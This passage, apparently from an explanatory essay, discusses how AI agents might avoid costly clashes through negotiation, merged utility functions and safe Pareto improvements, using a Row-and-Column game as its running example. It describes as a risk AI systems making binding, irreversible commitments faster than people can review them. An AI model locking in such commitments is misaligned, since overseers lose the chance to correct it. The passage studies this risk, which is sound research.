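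People who are less worried about such clashes expect capable agents to reach agreements much as companies do now, only faster. A clash leaves both sides worse off than they could be, so parties that can easily negotiate and enforce contracts have good reason to agree. Advanced AI systems might be unusually good at this. They could verify each other's code, replace their separate goals with a compromise, or jointly build a successor that pursues the compromise and give it their resources.

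The running example gives this view some support. Suppose Row and Column merge into one agent that maximises a weighted sum of their payoffs. If Row's points count between two and eight times as much as Column's, the merged agent chooses mutual cooperation. The companies could disagree widely about the weights and still get this result, which is better for both than accepting the other's target. But the merged agent favours Column if Row's relative weight is below that range and Row if it is above, so each company has a reason to argue for a weight outside it. In games whose frontier has no sharp corner, almost any change in the weights changes who gets what, so merging would reopen the original dispute.

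Evidence is mixed on whether talking is enough. DiGiovanni and colleagues describe a 1991 result by Rabin on players who can talk before they choose their moves. Talking guarantees each player the same floor that renegotiating programs do, but only if the players know each other's strategies. Messages greatly improved coordination in some experiments with people, but made it worse for language models in one battle of the sexes game.

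The two sides differ less than this suggests, because the Center on Long-Term Risk also expects that advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without special effort. It argues that "probably" isn't good enough when a failure could be catastrophic. The main dispute is therefore whether a mistake could be corrected. If Row's and Column's companies notice the clash in round 20 and can replace their agents, they have lost 12 rounds of cooperation and can start again. They may have no second chance if they have locked their agents in, or if the first clash is a war.

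The lighter measures are probably enough for most commercial agents today, because a company can intervene and the stakes of a single dispute are limited. Systems that can make binding commitments faster than anyone can review them are a greater concern, and there is little evidence on how they would behave. The center plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, but it expects clear failures in only a small fraction of high-stakes cases and isn't sure how well the results would apply to later systems.
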